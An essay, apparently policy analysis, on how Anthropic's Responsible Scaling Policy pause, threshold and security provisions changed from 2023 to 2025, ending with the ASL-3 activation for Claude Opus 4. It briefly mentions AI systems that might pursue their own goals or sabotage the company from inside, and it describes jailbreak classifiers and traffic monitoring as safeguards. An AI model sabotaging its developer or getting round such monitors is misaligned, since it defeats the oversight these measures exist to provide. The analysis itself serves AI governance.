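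Anthropic could release a withdrawn model again once the company could meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. The policy does not mention interim measures as another route to re-release. Read literally, the policy allowed interim measures to keep a model on sale but not to return it to sale after a withdrawal. This would give Anthropic a reason to have interim measures ready before it needed them.

### The training pause

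The third provision is the only one in section 6.2 that contains the word "pause". Anthropic will not train models with "comparable or greater capabilities" to one that requires the ASL-3 Security Standard. It will monitor models' capabilities during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. If a model in pretraining matches or exceeds the capabilities of the model that requires the standard, Anthropic will pause training until it has implemented the standard and "established it is sufficient for the model".

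Another footnote sets the comparison at "1x or more" of the flagged model's effective compute. If the flagged model has an effective compute of 10 units, a training run at 6 units may continue until it reaches 10, but a run at 14 must stop. Both better methods and more chips count towards the limit.

Because that limit has no margin below it, a run at 9.9 units could continue under ASL-2 security, even though its weights would be almost as useful to a thief as the flagged model's. This is less worrying if the flagged model is some way short of being dangerous, which is possible because Anthropic would flag any model whose danger it could not rule out.

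The measure is also rough. Anthropic planned to track effective compute with a weighted mix of data on relevant subjects, such as coding and science, and acknowledged that how to do this was an open research question. In a weighted mix, weakness in one subject can offset strength in another. A new model that was better than the flagged one at biology but worse at coding might score below 1x, and its training might continue even though its most dangerous ability was greater.

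Under the same footnote, Anthropic could restart training once it met the security requirements, "regardless of whether the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is satisfied". It could therefore keep training powerful models without knowing how to release them safely. The 2023 policy had also allowed this, but less clearly.

The pause is therefore mainly a protection against theft. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic expected to require a strong case addressing the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. But the footnote would apparently allow training to continue before that case was ready, as long as security was in place.

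Still, the commitment to pause training is firm by industry standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies for SaferAI and found that most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Anthropic wrote that it "will pause training". Karnofsky later described the older policy as containing "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, but this commitment is explicit.

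Anthropic promised less preparation for a pause than before. It said it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses and run exercises for incidents, including a training pause, but it no longer promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause.

### What changed from 2023

The two versions require different actions when the safeguards for a model are missing:

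| Activity | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause training of the model until the containment measures are ready, including a definition of ASL-4 | Pause pretraining of any model at or above the flagged model's level until ASL-3 security is ready |
| Holding the weights | If the model has already passed the next level, lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them | Use interim security measures; if none is adequate, delete the weights |
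| Serving a released model | Stop deployment to new customers; in an emergency, add the minimum safeguards for existing ones | Use interim measures; if none is adequate, withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one |
| Releasing a new model | Wait for the ASL-3 deployment measures | Wait for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard or, on one reading, use interim measures |

The 2023 text left deletion for executives to discuss, whereas under the 2024 text it follows if interim measures fail. But the 2024 text also explicitly allows Anthropic to use the isolated network instead, so the new rule is stricter in its wording and perhaps no more likely to lead to a deletion.

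The 2024 text made the rules for a released model looser in one way and stricter in two. It dropped the automatic stop on new customers, so Anthropic could keep signing people up as long as its interim measures were good enough. But those measures had to match ASL-3, whereas the 2023 emergency safeguards only had to allow "responsible continued service". The text also explicitly required Anthropic to withdraw the model if the interim measures failed.

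The 2024 text is harder to interpret for a finished model that nobody outside the company has used. Under Section 6.1, Anthropic may deploy or store a model if the model is far enough below the thresholds, or if Anthropic has implemented the ASL-3 safeguards and checked that the model does not need more. An interim measure meets neither condition, which suggests that a new model would have to wait. However, Section 6.2 covers "any scenario" and allows interim measures "in the deployment context" without limiting them to models already on sale.

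The words "de-deploy" and "customer experience" suggest that the drafters were thinking mostly of a model already in use, perhaps one that had proved more capable than Anthropic first believed. The broader reading still seems slightly better, because section 6.2 is meant for cases where the ordinary conditions are not met. If the broader reading is right, this was the largest loosening in the 2024 version, because the 2023 stopgaps applied only to existing customers.

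The training pause became broader in one respect, covering every pretraining run that reached the flagged model's level, whereas the 2023 procedure mostly concerned the model that had set off a test. Anthropic could still continue any run below the flagged model's level.

Anthropic also dropped the requirement to conduct a detailed post-mortem and revise the policy after training a model past the next level or facing an emergency with a released model. It added a promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. This partly addresses Anderson-Samways and colleagues' objection that the 2023 policy contained no such duty, although Anthropic would be notifying the government about the model, not necessarily about a pause.

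GovAI summarised all the versions before 3.0 as a commitment to pause "the development and deployment process" if Anthropic could not implement the required protections before reaching the next level. That summary is about right for training under version 2.0 but too strong for deployment, because it leaves out the interim measures. Stelling and colleagues used a benchmark closer to the 2024 wording. They wanted companies to commit to pausing development or deployment "until sufficient controls are implemented". A substitute that matched ASL-3 would presumably be a sufficient control.

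Anthropic's changelog listed changes to its thresholds, testing, safeguards and reports, but had no entry for the new rules on what the company must stop doing. Anthropic described the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Such omissions are common. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety policies and called a change "silent" if the company's own account of the revision did not identify it. By a strict standard, 64% of material changes were silent. Changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often than changes that strengthened one, at 70% against 52%. These figures depend on many judgment calls. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked about a third of the entries individually. The new rules on pausing look like a silent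 change by this definition, even if some of them are stricter.

A separate footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the Required Safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a Capability Threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. To do so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. GovAI regarded the footnote as a broader version of the 2023 emergency exception.

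### Whether interim security could end the training pause

Version 2.0 does not make clear whether Anthropic may resume pretraining a stronger model before it meets the ASL-3 Security Standard across the company, if it has moved a flagged model to an isolated network and judges this as safe as ASL-3 security.

The argument for allowing an interim measure in place of a pause is that Anthropic stops training because thieves might steal the new weights. If the measure gives "the same level of assurance" as the standard, the weights would be just as safe and a pause would achieve nothing. Anthropic's own example of an interim measure is also hard to separate from the standard, since the isolated network itself has to meet the ASL-3 Standard. If Anthropic could build such a network large enough for a training run, it could argue that it had implemented the standard where it mattered.

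But the training provision does not mention interim measures. It requires Anthropic to pause until it has "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", and the footnote about restarting also refers to the standard. Elsewhere in section 6.2, Anthropic uses interim measures when it has not yet implemented the standard. If using them counted as implementing it, the separate training provision would add very little, because Anthropic could use interim measures to avoid both deletion and a pause.

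Weights are also easier to protect in storage than in training. A finished model can be kept on a small network that hardly anyone can reach, while a large training run uses a great many machines and needs engineers to watch it, fix faults and change the software. Protecting stored weights is therefore not good evidence that a company can protect weights in training. The stricter reading is better, and under it interim security lets the company keep the flagged model but not resume training.

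Even on the strict reading, when the pause ended would have depended on how people at Anthropic interpreted the standard. Karnofsky, writing about the company's efforts to meet the standard and not about a pause, reported that the goal of "ASL-3 security" had different interpretations. One was achievable but not very ambitious, and another was ambitious but, in his opinion, not reasonably achievable. A training pause might have been short under the first interpretation, but under the second it could have lasted until Anthropic changed the policy.

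Anthropic also had to establish that the standard was sufficient for the new model. This probably refers to the follow-up assessment of whether a model was still far enough from needing ASL-4 safeguards. A training run that had gone well past the flagged model might therefore have stayed paused even after ASL-3 security was complete.

### Whether the pause covered fine-tuning

The wording also leaves unclear whether Anthropic could keep fine-tuning the flagged model if it lacked the ASL-3 security that the model already needed. Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining, and this can add a lot to what it can do.

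The pause seems to cover fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The provision opens with a broad promise not to "train models" as capable as the flagged one, and a fine-tuned version of that model would normally be at least as capable as the original. Under a general rule in section 4.3 of version 2.0, Anthropic will also restrict "further scaling" if it cannot show that it has met the ASL-3 safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic had defined scaling broadly enough to include improvements in algorithms. Including fine-tuning also fits the reason for the pause, because fine-tuning can make stolen weights more dangerous without any new pretraining.

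Nearly everything else in the provision concerns pretraining. The heading is "Monitoring pretraining", Anthropic promises to monitor models "in pretraining", and the sentence about pausing applies to a "pretraining model". The numerical test, a limit of 1x effective compute, would also be a poor way to detect improvements from fine-tuning. Elsewhere in version 2.0, Anthropic explains that it counts these improvements in months because it does not yet have a more precise way to measure them.

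A complete ban on fine-tuning could also have stopped Anthropic from making the flagged model safer, because developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

On balance, the narrower reading fits the policy's wording better, so Anthropic could probably have continued to fine-tune a flagged model whose pretraining was complete. The interim security measures might have made this difficult, since engineers cannot easily work on weights in an isolated network. If Anthropic had flagged the model partway through pretraining, that run would have had to stop, because the unfinished model would already have been at 1x of its own effective compute.

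If the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. So either of them could have adopted the narrower reading while a decision about a model was pending, and the public might have learned of it only from a later version of the policy.

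## How the 2024 rewrite changed when a pause would begin

The rules in section 6.2 apply only once Anthropic has determined that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards, and version 2.0 also changed how the company would determine this. The 2023 policy used a test score, but from October 2024 a model would need the safeguards if Anthropic could not argue convincingly that the model was still far from a Capability Threshold. This change could make a pause start earlier or later, depending on the danger and on how demanding the judges of the argument were.

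### From a test score to an affirmative case

Under the 2023 text, training continued unless a model showed a dangerous ability in a test. Version 2.0 instead requires Anthropic to show that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold, barring "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Such enhancements, which include better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, make a finished model more capable.

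Staff have to do four things to make this case. They map the most likely and most damaging ways someone could misuse the model, and argue that they haven't missed an important one. They run tests that give strong evidence the model lacks the skills needed for that misuse. They try to draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could, using versions without safety training because someone who stole the model could remove that training. Finally, they informally forecast how much the test results might improve before the next assessment.

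The findings go into a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether there is a good enough case that the model is below the threshold. If there isn't, Anthropic must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The model then needs ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic has to pause comparable training if the security is not ready.

This default is stricter than the 2023 rule when results are ambiguous. A model that passed two of the five autonomy tasks in version 1.0 would not have set off the alarm, which required three. Under version 2.0, a similar result could leave Anthropic unable to rule out the danger, and that alone would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic expected there might be "a substantial period" when it could not rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

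The old test was also crude. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that if the five tasks were a sample of a larger set, a model that could pass more than half of the set might well pass only two of the five. A model with a 60% chance of passing each task would pass fewer than three about a third of the time.

In its changelog, Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first was that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too conservative for the actual level of concern. The second was that its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them in advance was impractical. For example, Anthropic had already replaced the five autonomy tasks.

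Anthropic had made a good case for fixed tests in its May 2024 reflections. It wrote that results specified in advance "help avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", even if the limits are somewhat arbitrary. It also hoped to combine more kinds of evidence while keeping its commitments verifiable from outside. Version 2.0 combined more kinds of evidence but made the commitments somewhat harder to verify, because judging whether a company has been too easily convinced by its own argument is much harder for an outsider than comparing a published score with a published limit.

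### Who decides that the alarm has gone off

In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of the new version, one commenter objected that the trigger for a pause now depended on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was taking over as Responsible Scaling Officer. The commenter thought a chief executive had a huge incentive to release models, since holding them back might put the company at risk.

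Another commenter replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either. On this commenter's reading, staff would first make the case that a model was below the threshold, and the executives could then only approve or reject that case, so they had an extra veto but could not overrule a warning. The critic retracted part of the objection but still thought that the 2023 triggers were at least meant to be objective.

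The reply was right about the old tests but probably too generous about the executives. The executives make the "ultimate determination" and manage the people who write the report, and version 2.0 has no rule for when the staff have doubts and the executives don't. The executives must inform the board and the LTBT before going ahead with a deployment, but they don't need approval from either.

The change matters most after an alarming test result, which would no longer trigger a pause by itself. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause first, and it needed a board vote to resume training if the result was a false alarm. Under version 2.0, staff could redesign the test and run it again without a board vote. Anthropic aimed to finish an assessment and reach a decision within about a month, but the policy did not require it to stop training in the meantime.

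*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* makes the related criticism that, with fewer fixed requirements, the decision-making procedure becomes very important, yet it is little more than two executives deciding. The reviewer suggested strong outside auditing as a more ambitious alternative. Anthropic promised to ask internal teams and outside experts for feedback, though mainly to improve its methods for next time. The executives would "likely" seek feedback before deciding, but only on "high-stakes issues."

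The critic in the LessWrong discussion also doubted that Anthropic could keep its promise to explain why its tests gave the results they did, since nobody can yet explain most of what these models do. It seems likelier that Anthropic meant something more modest, like the check it had already asked for in 2023. A person would read the records of failed attempts to make sure the model had not failed for a trivial reason, such as getting stuck in a loop. Staff can do that without understanding the model's inner workings.

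### The lost buffer and the longer interval

Anthropic dropped the 6× safety buffer because, it said, the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence, though it still called the buffer an aspirational goal. That was a fair description of a number it had been unable to verify, but the replacement is weak. Staff have to make a forecast, but no result prevents training from continuing. In a footnote, Anthropic hoped that these estimates would improve until it could rely on them "for risk judgments", which implies that it could not yet.

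The 2024 policy kept some safety margin. Its standard of proof allowed for the possibility that someone would steal or modify a model in the months after testing. Another footnote let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training of a model "just barely below" a threshold to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready. It is odd that a model could be barely below the threshold and still count as sufficiently far from it. Under the 2023 policy, such a model should already have triggered a test and a pause in training, but under the 2024 policy the officer could choose whether to impose a limit.

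Anthropic also lengthened the interval for retesting a model as fine-tuning and tools improved, from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. For example, Anthropic said the round of tests that finished three days late was better for the delay because staff had used the time to get more out of the model.

Rough figures suggest that Anthropic could not safely have doubled the testing interval from three months to six and kept the old 6× buffer. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were worth a factor of 3 in effective compute each year. At that rate, three months would add a factor of about 1.3 and six months about 1.7. If a new model also had almost four times the effective compute of the last one tested, the total increase could reach about 5.3× under the three-month rule, which is within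 the buffer, but about 6.9× under the six-month rule, which exceeds it.

The six-month limit is also loose. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months of improvements had accumulated, and to begin a full assessment if they had. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* gives the example of a check at five and a half months and another at seven and a half, which would delay the full assessment well past six months. A commenter thought Anthropic only meant to specify when tests should start, because nobody knows in advance how long they will take. The reviewer agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but wanted a commitment that outsiders could cite.

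Six months seemed acceptable to this reviewer in 2024. Once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, the reviewer would be uncomfortable relying on a months-old assessment when Anthropic could test the final model before release. The drawback of testing just before release is that a company waiting to release a product has a reason to rush the tests.

The 2023 text explicitly required tests during a training run if effective compute reached the fourfold point before the run ended. Version 2.0 omits that wording. Anthropic probably still meant to test mid-run, since it planned to track effective compute during pretraining and described a fourfold increase as the default limit on further training.

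Anthropic also changed its standard for how hard testers should try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. In 2023, a model counted as ASL-3 if extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost could bring out the dangerous ability. Under version 2.0, staff should match the effort they would expect from a real attacker. This is more realistic, but staff have to guess what that effort would be. Anthropic had noticed in May 2024 that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to bring out an ability and training the model to have it.

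An affirmative case depends heavily on this work, because a model will look safe if nobody has tried hard to draw out its abilities. In its report on Claude 3, Anthropic said it expected that its teams had "substantially under-elicited" the model's abilities. By October it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, but the reviewer did not believe this. An Anthropic employee then clarified that the teams had missed a significant amount of the model's ability, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that it was unlikely to have crossed one. The reviewer had made much the same point about the thresholds, so the disagreement was mostly about Anthropic's wording. However, a similar shortfall would matter much more for a model near a threshold.

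### A checkpoint for autonomy and a threshold for AI research

The 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model showed signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 turned this into a checkpoint, which a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. At that point, Anthropic would run more tests, publish an update on its progress and specify the safeguards for automated AI research in more detail. It would also "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard.

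Anthropic said it had chosen the old threshold partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the dangers. It now believed that autonomy at this level did not call for ASL-3. The critic on LessWrong complained that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning. That complaint is mostly fair, because the changelog gives the new conclusion without the evidence for it.

The checkpoint could still lead to a pause indirectly. While a model is below it, Anthropic may assume that the model is below the new threshold for automated AI research. Once the model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic can no longer assume this and has to make the full case for it. If Anthropic can't, the model counts as having crossed that threshold and needs at least ASL-3 security.

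A model crosses this threshold if it can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it can dramatically speed up AI progress. To define the second condition, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, computing power grew by 4.2× a year, better algorithms contributed 2.8× and improvements after pretraining contributed 3×. Multiplied together, these give about 35× a year. Two such years compressed into one would give 35 × 35, or 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000×.

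This is a high bar. A 35× increase is about five doublings, two from more computing power and three from everything else. Twice the pace would be ten doublings, or about 1,000×. If computing power still supplied only two, everything else would have to supply eight instead of three. On this basis, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calculates that other sources of progress would need to speed up by a factor of 2.7. The reviewer also warned that if Anthropic waited to observe a 1,000× year, progress would be even faster by then. Anthropic could avoid this by acting on a projection, which the definition allows.

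The added threshold looked stricter because the 2023 policy had mentioned automated AI research only in Anthropic's early guesses about ASL-4. But a model that could do a researcher's entire job could almost certainly have passed three of the five old autonomy tasks, so models would have reached the 2023 threshold earlier. The new threshold therefore offset part of the loosening that the checkpoint had introduced.

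Cyberattacks stopped being a trigger. Version 1.0 had listed them with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as misuse that could make a model ASL-3. By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic had a warning test for them, and *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* quotes the company's informal estimate of a 5% chance that three more months of work would set it off. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised only to investigate cyber abilities, with tests either before or after release. It thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities.

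Anthropic fixed the baseline for the weapons threshold at what people could find online in 2023. This largely answered Vaniver's worry that a model could become less restricted simply because dangerous information had spread. However, the public cannot check a model against the list of specific weapons abilities that would call for stronger protection, because Anthropic treats that list as sensitive.

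### Less money set aside, but still a rehearsal

Version 2.0 drops the promise to plan and pay for a pause, including the parts about delayed releases and partners' access to existing models.

The remaining measures, staff warnings and rehearsals, cost much less. Rehearsals are useful because people who have practised stopping a training run are less likely to argue about who can order it or forget to secure the weights. But rehearsals do not provide money for salaries or computing bills while a new model is delayed. Anthropic also promised to warn only "internal stakeholders", a group that does not obviously include investors or customers.

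The 2024 rewrite also changed the exercise from covering a pause in response to "evaluation warning signs", as it had in 2023, to covering one in response to "reaching Capability Thresholds". The later wording fits the new trigger, but it describes a moment when the danger may be closer.

### What the changelog left out

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and the changelog both describe the new version as more flexible but still committed to having adequate safeguards before training or deploying a model. That description is defensible in general terms, because Anthropic could still have to stop training if a model needed ASL-3 security. But changing how the company decides that a model needs those safeguards can change when a pause begins, or whether one happens at all, even if the commitment stays the same.

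The changelog has eleven entries. Five cover the new thresholds and tests, and in these Anthropic openly states that it has dropped the 6× buffer, doubled the interval and stopped treating autonomy as an automatic trigger. Four concern safeguards and the meaning of "ASL", and two concern reports and governance. None mentions the new rules in section 6.2, the removal of the financial promise or the change for cyberattacks.

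The last entry in the changelog was the obvious place to mention the financial promise, because it covers changes to the "procedural commitments" and the promise was one of these in version 1.0. Anthropic lists additions there, such as wider duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer and more outside advice, but no removals.

In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog, but the changelog attached to that version did not meet this standard. Anthropic did introduce the list as "the most notable changes", so it did not claim the list was complete. Anyone could also compare the two documents, although version 2.0 has a different structure and a missing sentence is easy to overlook.

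## The 2025 texts: the same clause with different conditions around it

Section 6.2 has the same wording in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, so the rules on interim measures, stronger restrictions and the training pause did not change from October 2024 to February 2026. But those rules apply only when a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place immediately. Anthropic could therefore change their effect without editing them. Version 2.1 changed the thresholds that determine which abilities require which safeguards, and version 2.2 changed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which defines what ASL-3 security safeguards have to achieve.

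### Reviewing the thresholds instead of defining ASL-4

The 2023 text required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before it trained a model past the ASL-3 tests. In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, because Capability Thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a fair point, since a model can be close to a dangerous ability in AI research and far from one in biology, and so may not move up a level at any single moment.

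Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades a model's safeguards, add any threshold for which the upgraded safeguards would not be enough, and check that the model is still well short of it. Section 4.3 makes this check a condition for training and deploying models above the current threshold, so an unfinished check could still delay training or deployment.

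The new duty required less preparation, though. Anthropic had to name the next danger and judge that the model was far from it, which it could do during the upgrade, but it no longer had to have the next set of warning tests ready.

Obsolete criticised the change on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. An Anthropic spokesperson told the outlet that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although Anthropic's changelog lists the decision under March 2025. Anthropic later added that the current policy defines thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete responded that the original promise had also covered detailed warning tests, which the current policy lacked. Both were right, but the tests matter more for a pause because Anthropic would use them to determine when to stop.

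Anthropic disclosed this change better than several of its 2024 changes. The version history on its website mentions only the new duty, but the changelog inside the policy also records the commitment Anthropic dropped.

### Thresholds beyond ASL-3

Version 2.1 has four thresholds where version 2.0 had two:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required Safeguards | Section 6.2 if they are missing |
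|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards | Applies in full |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards | No rule for missing ASL-4 safeguards |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case on misaligned goals | Applies to security; no clear rule for the written case |
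| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably a written case | No rule for missing ASL-4 safeguards |

A threshold's number doesn't always match the ASL number of the safeguards it requires. CBRN-4 probably calls for ASL-4 safeguards, while AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3 security. CBRN-4 is a much higher bar than CBRN-3. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

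The new thresholds made the policy stricter in one respect. Under version 2.0, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress needed at least ASL-3 security. From version 2.1, it needed at least ASL-4 security, which should stop even states from stealing the weights.

However, Anthropic did not extend section 6.2 to match. Suppose the company has all its ASL-3 safeguards in place and finds that a new model has reached CBRN-4. Section 6.2 covers only missing ASL-3 safeguards, so it would not require an interim measure, a withdrawal, a deletion or a training pause, even though this model is more dangerous than one that has only reached CBRN-3.

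Other parts of the policy partly fill the gap. A CBRN-4 model needs more than ASL-3 safeguards, so it meets neither of the conditions in section 6.1 for deploying or storing a model. Read literally, the policy would bar Anthropic from releasing the model or even keeping it. This is harsher than section 6.2, which allows stopgaps. A company in that position would probably amend the policy before deleting the model.

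In section 2, Anthropic also promises to describe the safeguards for each threshold "before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". If it had not described the ASL-4 standards, it would have to stop training before a model reached CBRN-4. But Anthropic could publish an ASL-4 standard, train a model past the threshold without meeting that standard, and still keep this promise. Doing so would be harder to reconcile with the policy's opening commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but that commitment comes with no procedure for ASL-4.

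The gap probably made little difference in 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection, and it would presumably have extended section 6.2 once it had worked out what ASL-4 involved. But a promise to pause matters most for the most dangerous models, and the 2025 texts covered those models with general principles that the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would have had to interpret.

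### A narrower security standard

Version 2.2 changed one footnote, in what Anthropic called "a minor revision". The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against attackers including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. In version 2.1, the footnote on employees committed Anthropic to controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 commits Anthropic to controls against "basic insider risk" and excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state.

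A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" describes permissions rather than skill, so a brilliant hacker in the sales department could be a basic insider. Someone who can request access but does not currently have it fits both definitions, though Anthropic presumably meant to exclude such people from the basic category.

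A company that can stop outsiders from stealing its model weights, but can't stop its own engineers from copying them, would probably fail the ASL-3 Security Standard under version 2.1. If one of its models needed that standard, section 6.2 would require the company to pause comparable training. Under version 2.2, the same company with the same security could pass, in which case section 6.2 would not apply and training could continue.

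Anthropic's changelog gives a reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, the company was worried about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works reliably, than through theft. Because relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, it thought they added little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

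The first argument is reasonable if the thief is an employee who wants to build a weapon, because few employees are likely to want that. It is less convincing for an employee who wants to sell or publish the weights, because a single theft could give many people an unguarded copy, and the incentive for such thefts grows as models become more valuable.

The argument about AI R&D-4 is weaker. A model that can do a junior researcher's job would also speed up research at a less careful company, or in a hostile state, if either got hold of it. ASL-3 security also has to be enough for every model between the ASL-3 thresholds and the next ones. A model just short of AI R&D-5 might speed up AI research considerably, yet the policy would not require Anthropic to protect it from an engineer with access.

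Dividing attackers into groups this way also has a problem, because criminal gangs are still in scope and they often break into companies by taking over an employee's account. If a company cannot stop an engineer from taking the weights, it may not be able to stop a criminal who has logged in as that engineer.

However, Anthropic did not leave the weights open to everyone in the excluded group. Its ASL-3 controls required a second person's approval for any access, and it promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. The exclusion reduced what Anthropic had to achieve before it could declare the standard met, which is what matters for section 6.2, but it may have affected actual security less.

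### The argument over who is an insider

The size of the exclusion depends on how many people can request access, which the policy doesn't specify, and on whether an "insider" has to work for Anthropic.

In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably falling short even of the narrower standard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, so copies of the weights are there too. The standard covers theft by corporate espionage teams. Habryka thought that if an executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably succeed. Habryka thought the arrangement contradicted the policy, but did not consider it especially reckless.

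Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every deployment environment and made no exceptions for cloud providers. Karnofsky instead said that the May update had put this threat out of scope. He read "insider" as including people at partner companies who had authorised access, and cited a US government definition that seemed to support him.

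Habryka had understood the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, or contractors at most, and so had the other people he asked. He estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include people who aren't authorised to access the weights themselves.

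Habryka's reading of "insider" seems more natural, because the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and the standard deals with partners' environments separately. If he was also right about the data centres, Anthropic had not met the ASL-3 Security Standard, and section 6.2 required it to take interim measures and pause comparable training. If Karnofsky was right, this threat gave Anthropic no reason to stop anything. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point, and that the exchange had made him more doubtful about putting so much detail in the policy.

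### The ASL-3 activation for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic announced its first ASL-3 protections, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The protections applied to Claude Opus 4, which came out that day. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had already decided to prepare the protections after launching its previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic chose to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready before they were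 required and to start learning from using them.

Opus 4 then performed clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tests, including tasks related to acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic was still running tests when it released the model. It could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but had not determined that it did.

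Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes this as a precaution, applying a higher standard than the company was sure it needed. That is accurate, but it makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was. Anthropic chose to start preparing early, but the policy did not allow it to release Opus 4 under ASL-2 because it could not yet show that the model was below the threshold.

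The main new deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers that blocked a narrow range of harmful information in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic expected that someone building a weapon would need help many times over a long period, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which could provide that help, rather than on hiding individual facts such as the formula for a nerve agent. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, monitored traffic with slower but more accurate systems, and planned to strengthen the classifiers against each new jailbreak within days to weeks. Vetted customers could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

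On security, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. Employees who needed the weights had to get a second person's approval, use a physical security key and give a reason, and their access expired after a limited time. Anthropic also began to restrict how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. This slows theft because the weights of a large model take up a lot of space. If they came to 1,000 gigabytes and a thief could send out only 10 gigabytes an hour without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 100 hours. Anthropic called its restrictions preliminary and expected to reach sufficiently low limits over time.

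Anthropic acknowledged that the first version was imperfect. Testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it could fix, and the company was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected the standard to require.

Neither the report nor the announcement mentions a pause in training or a delay to the release. If the safeguards were ready when Anthropic first needed them, section 6.2 required neither. Anthropic had wanted the policy to work this way since 2023. The activation is therefore good evidence that the policy could get Anthropic to build protections, but little evidence of whether the company would have paused without them.

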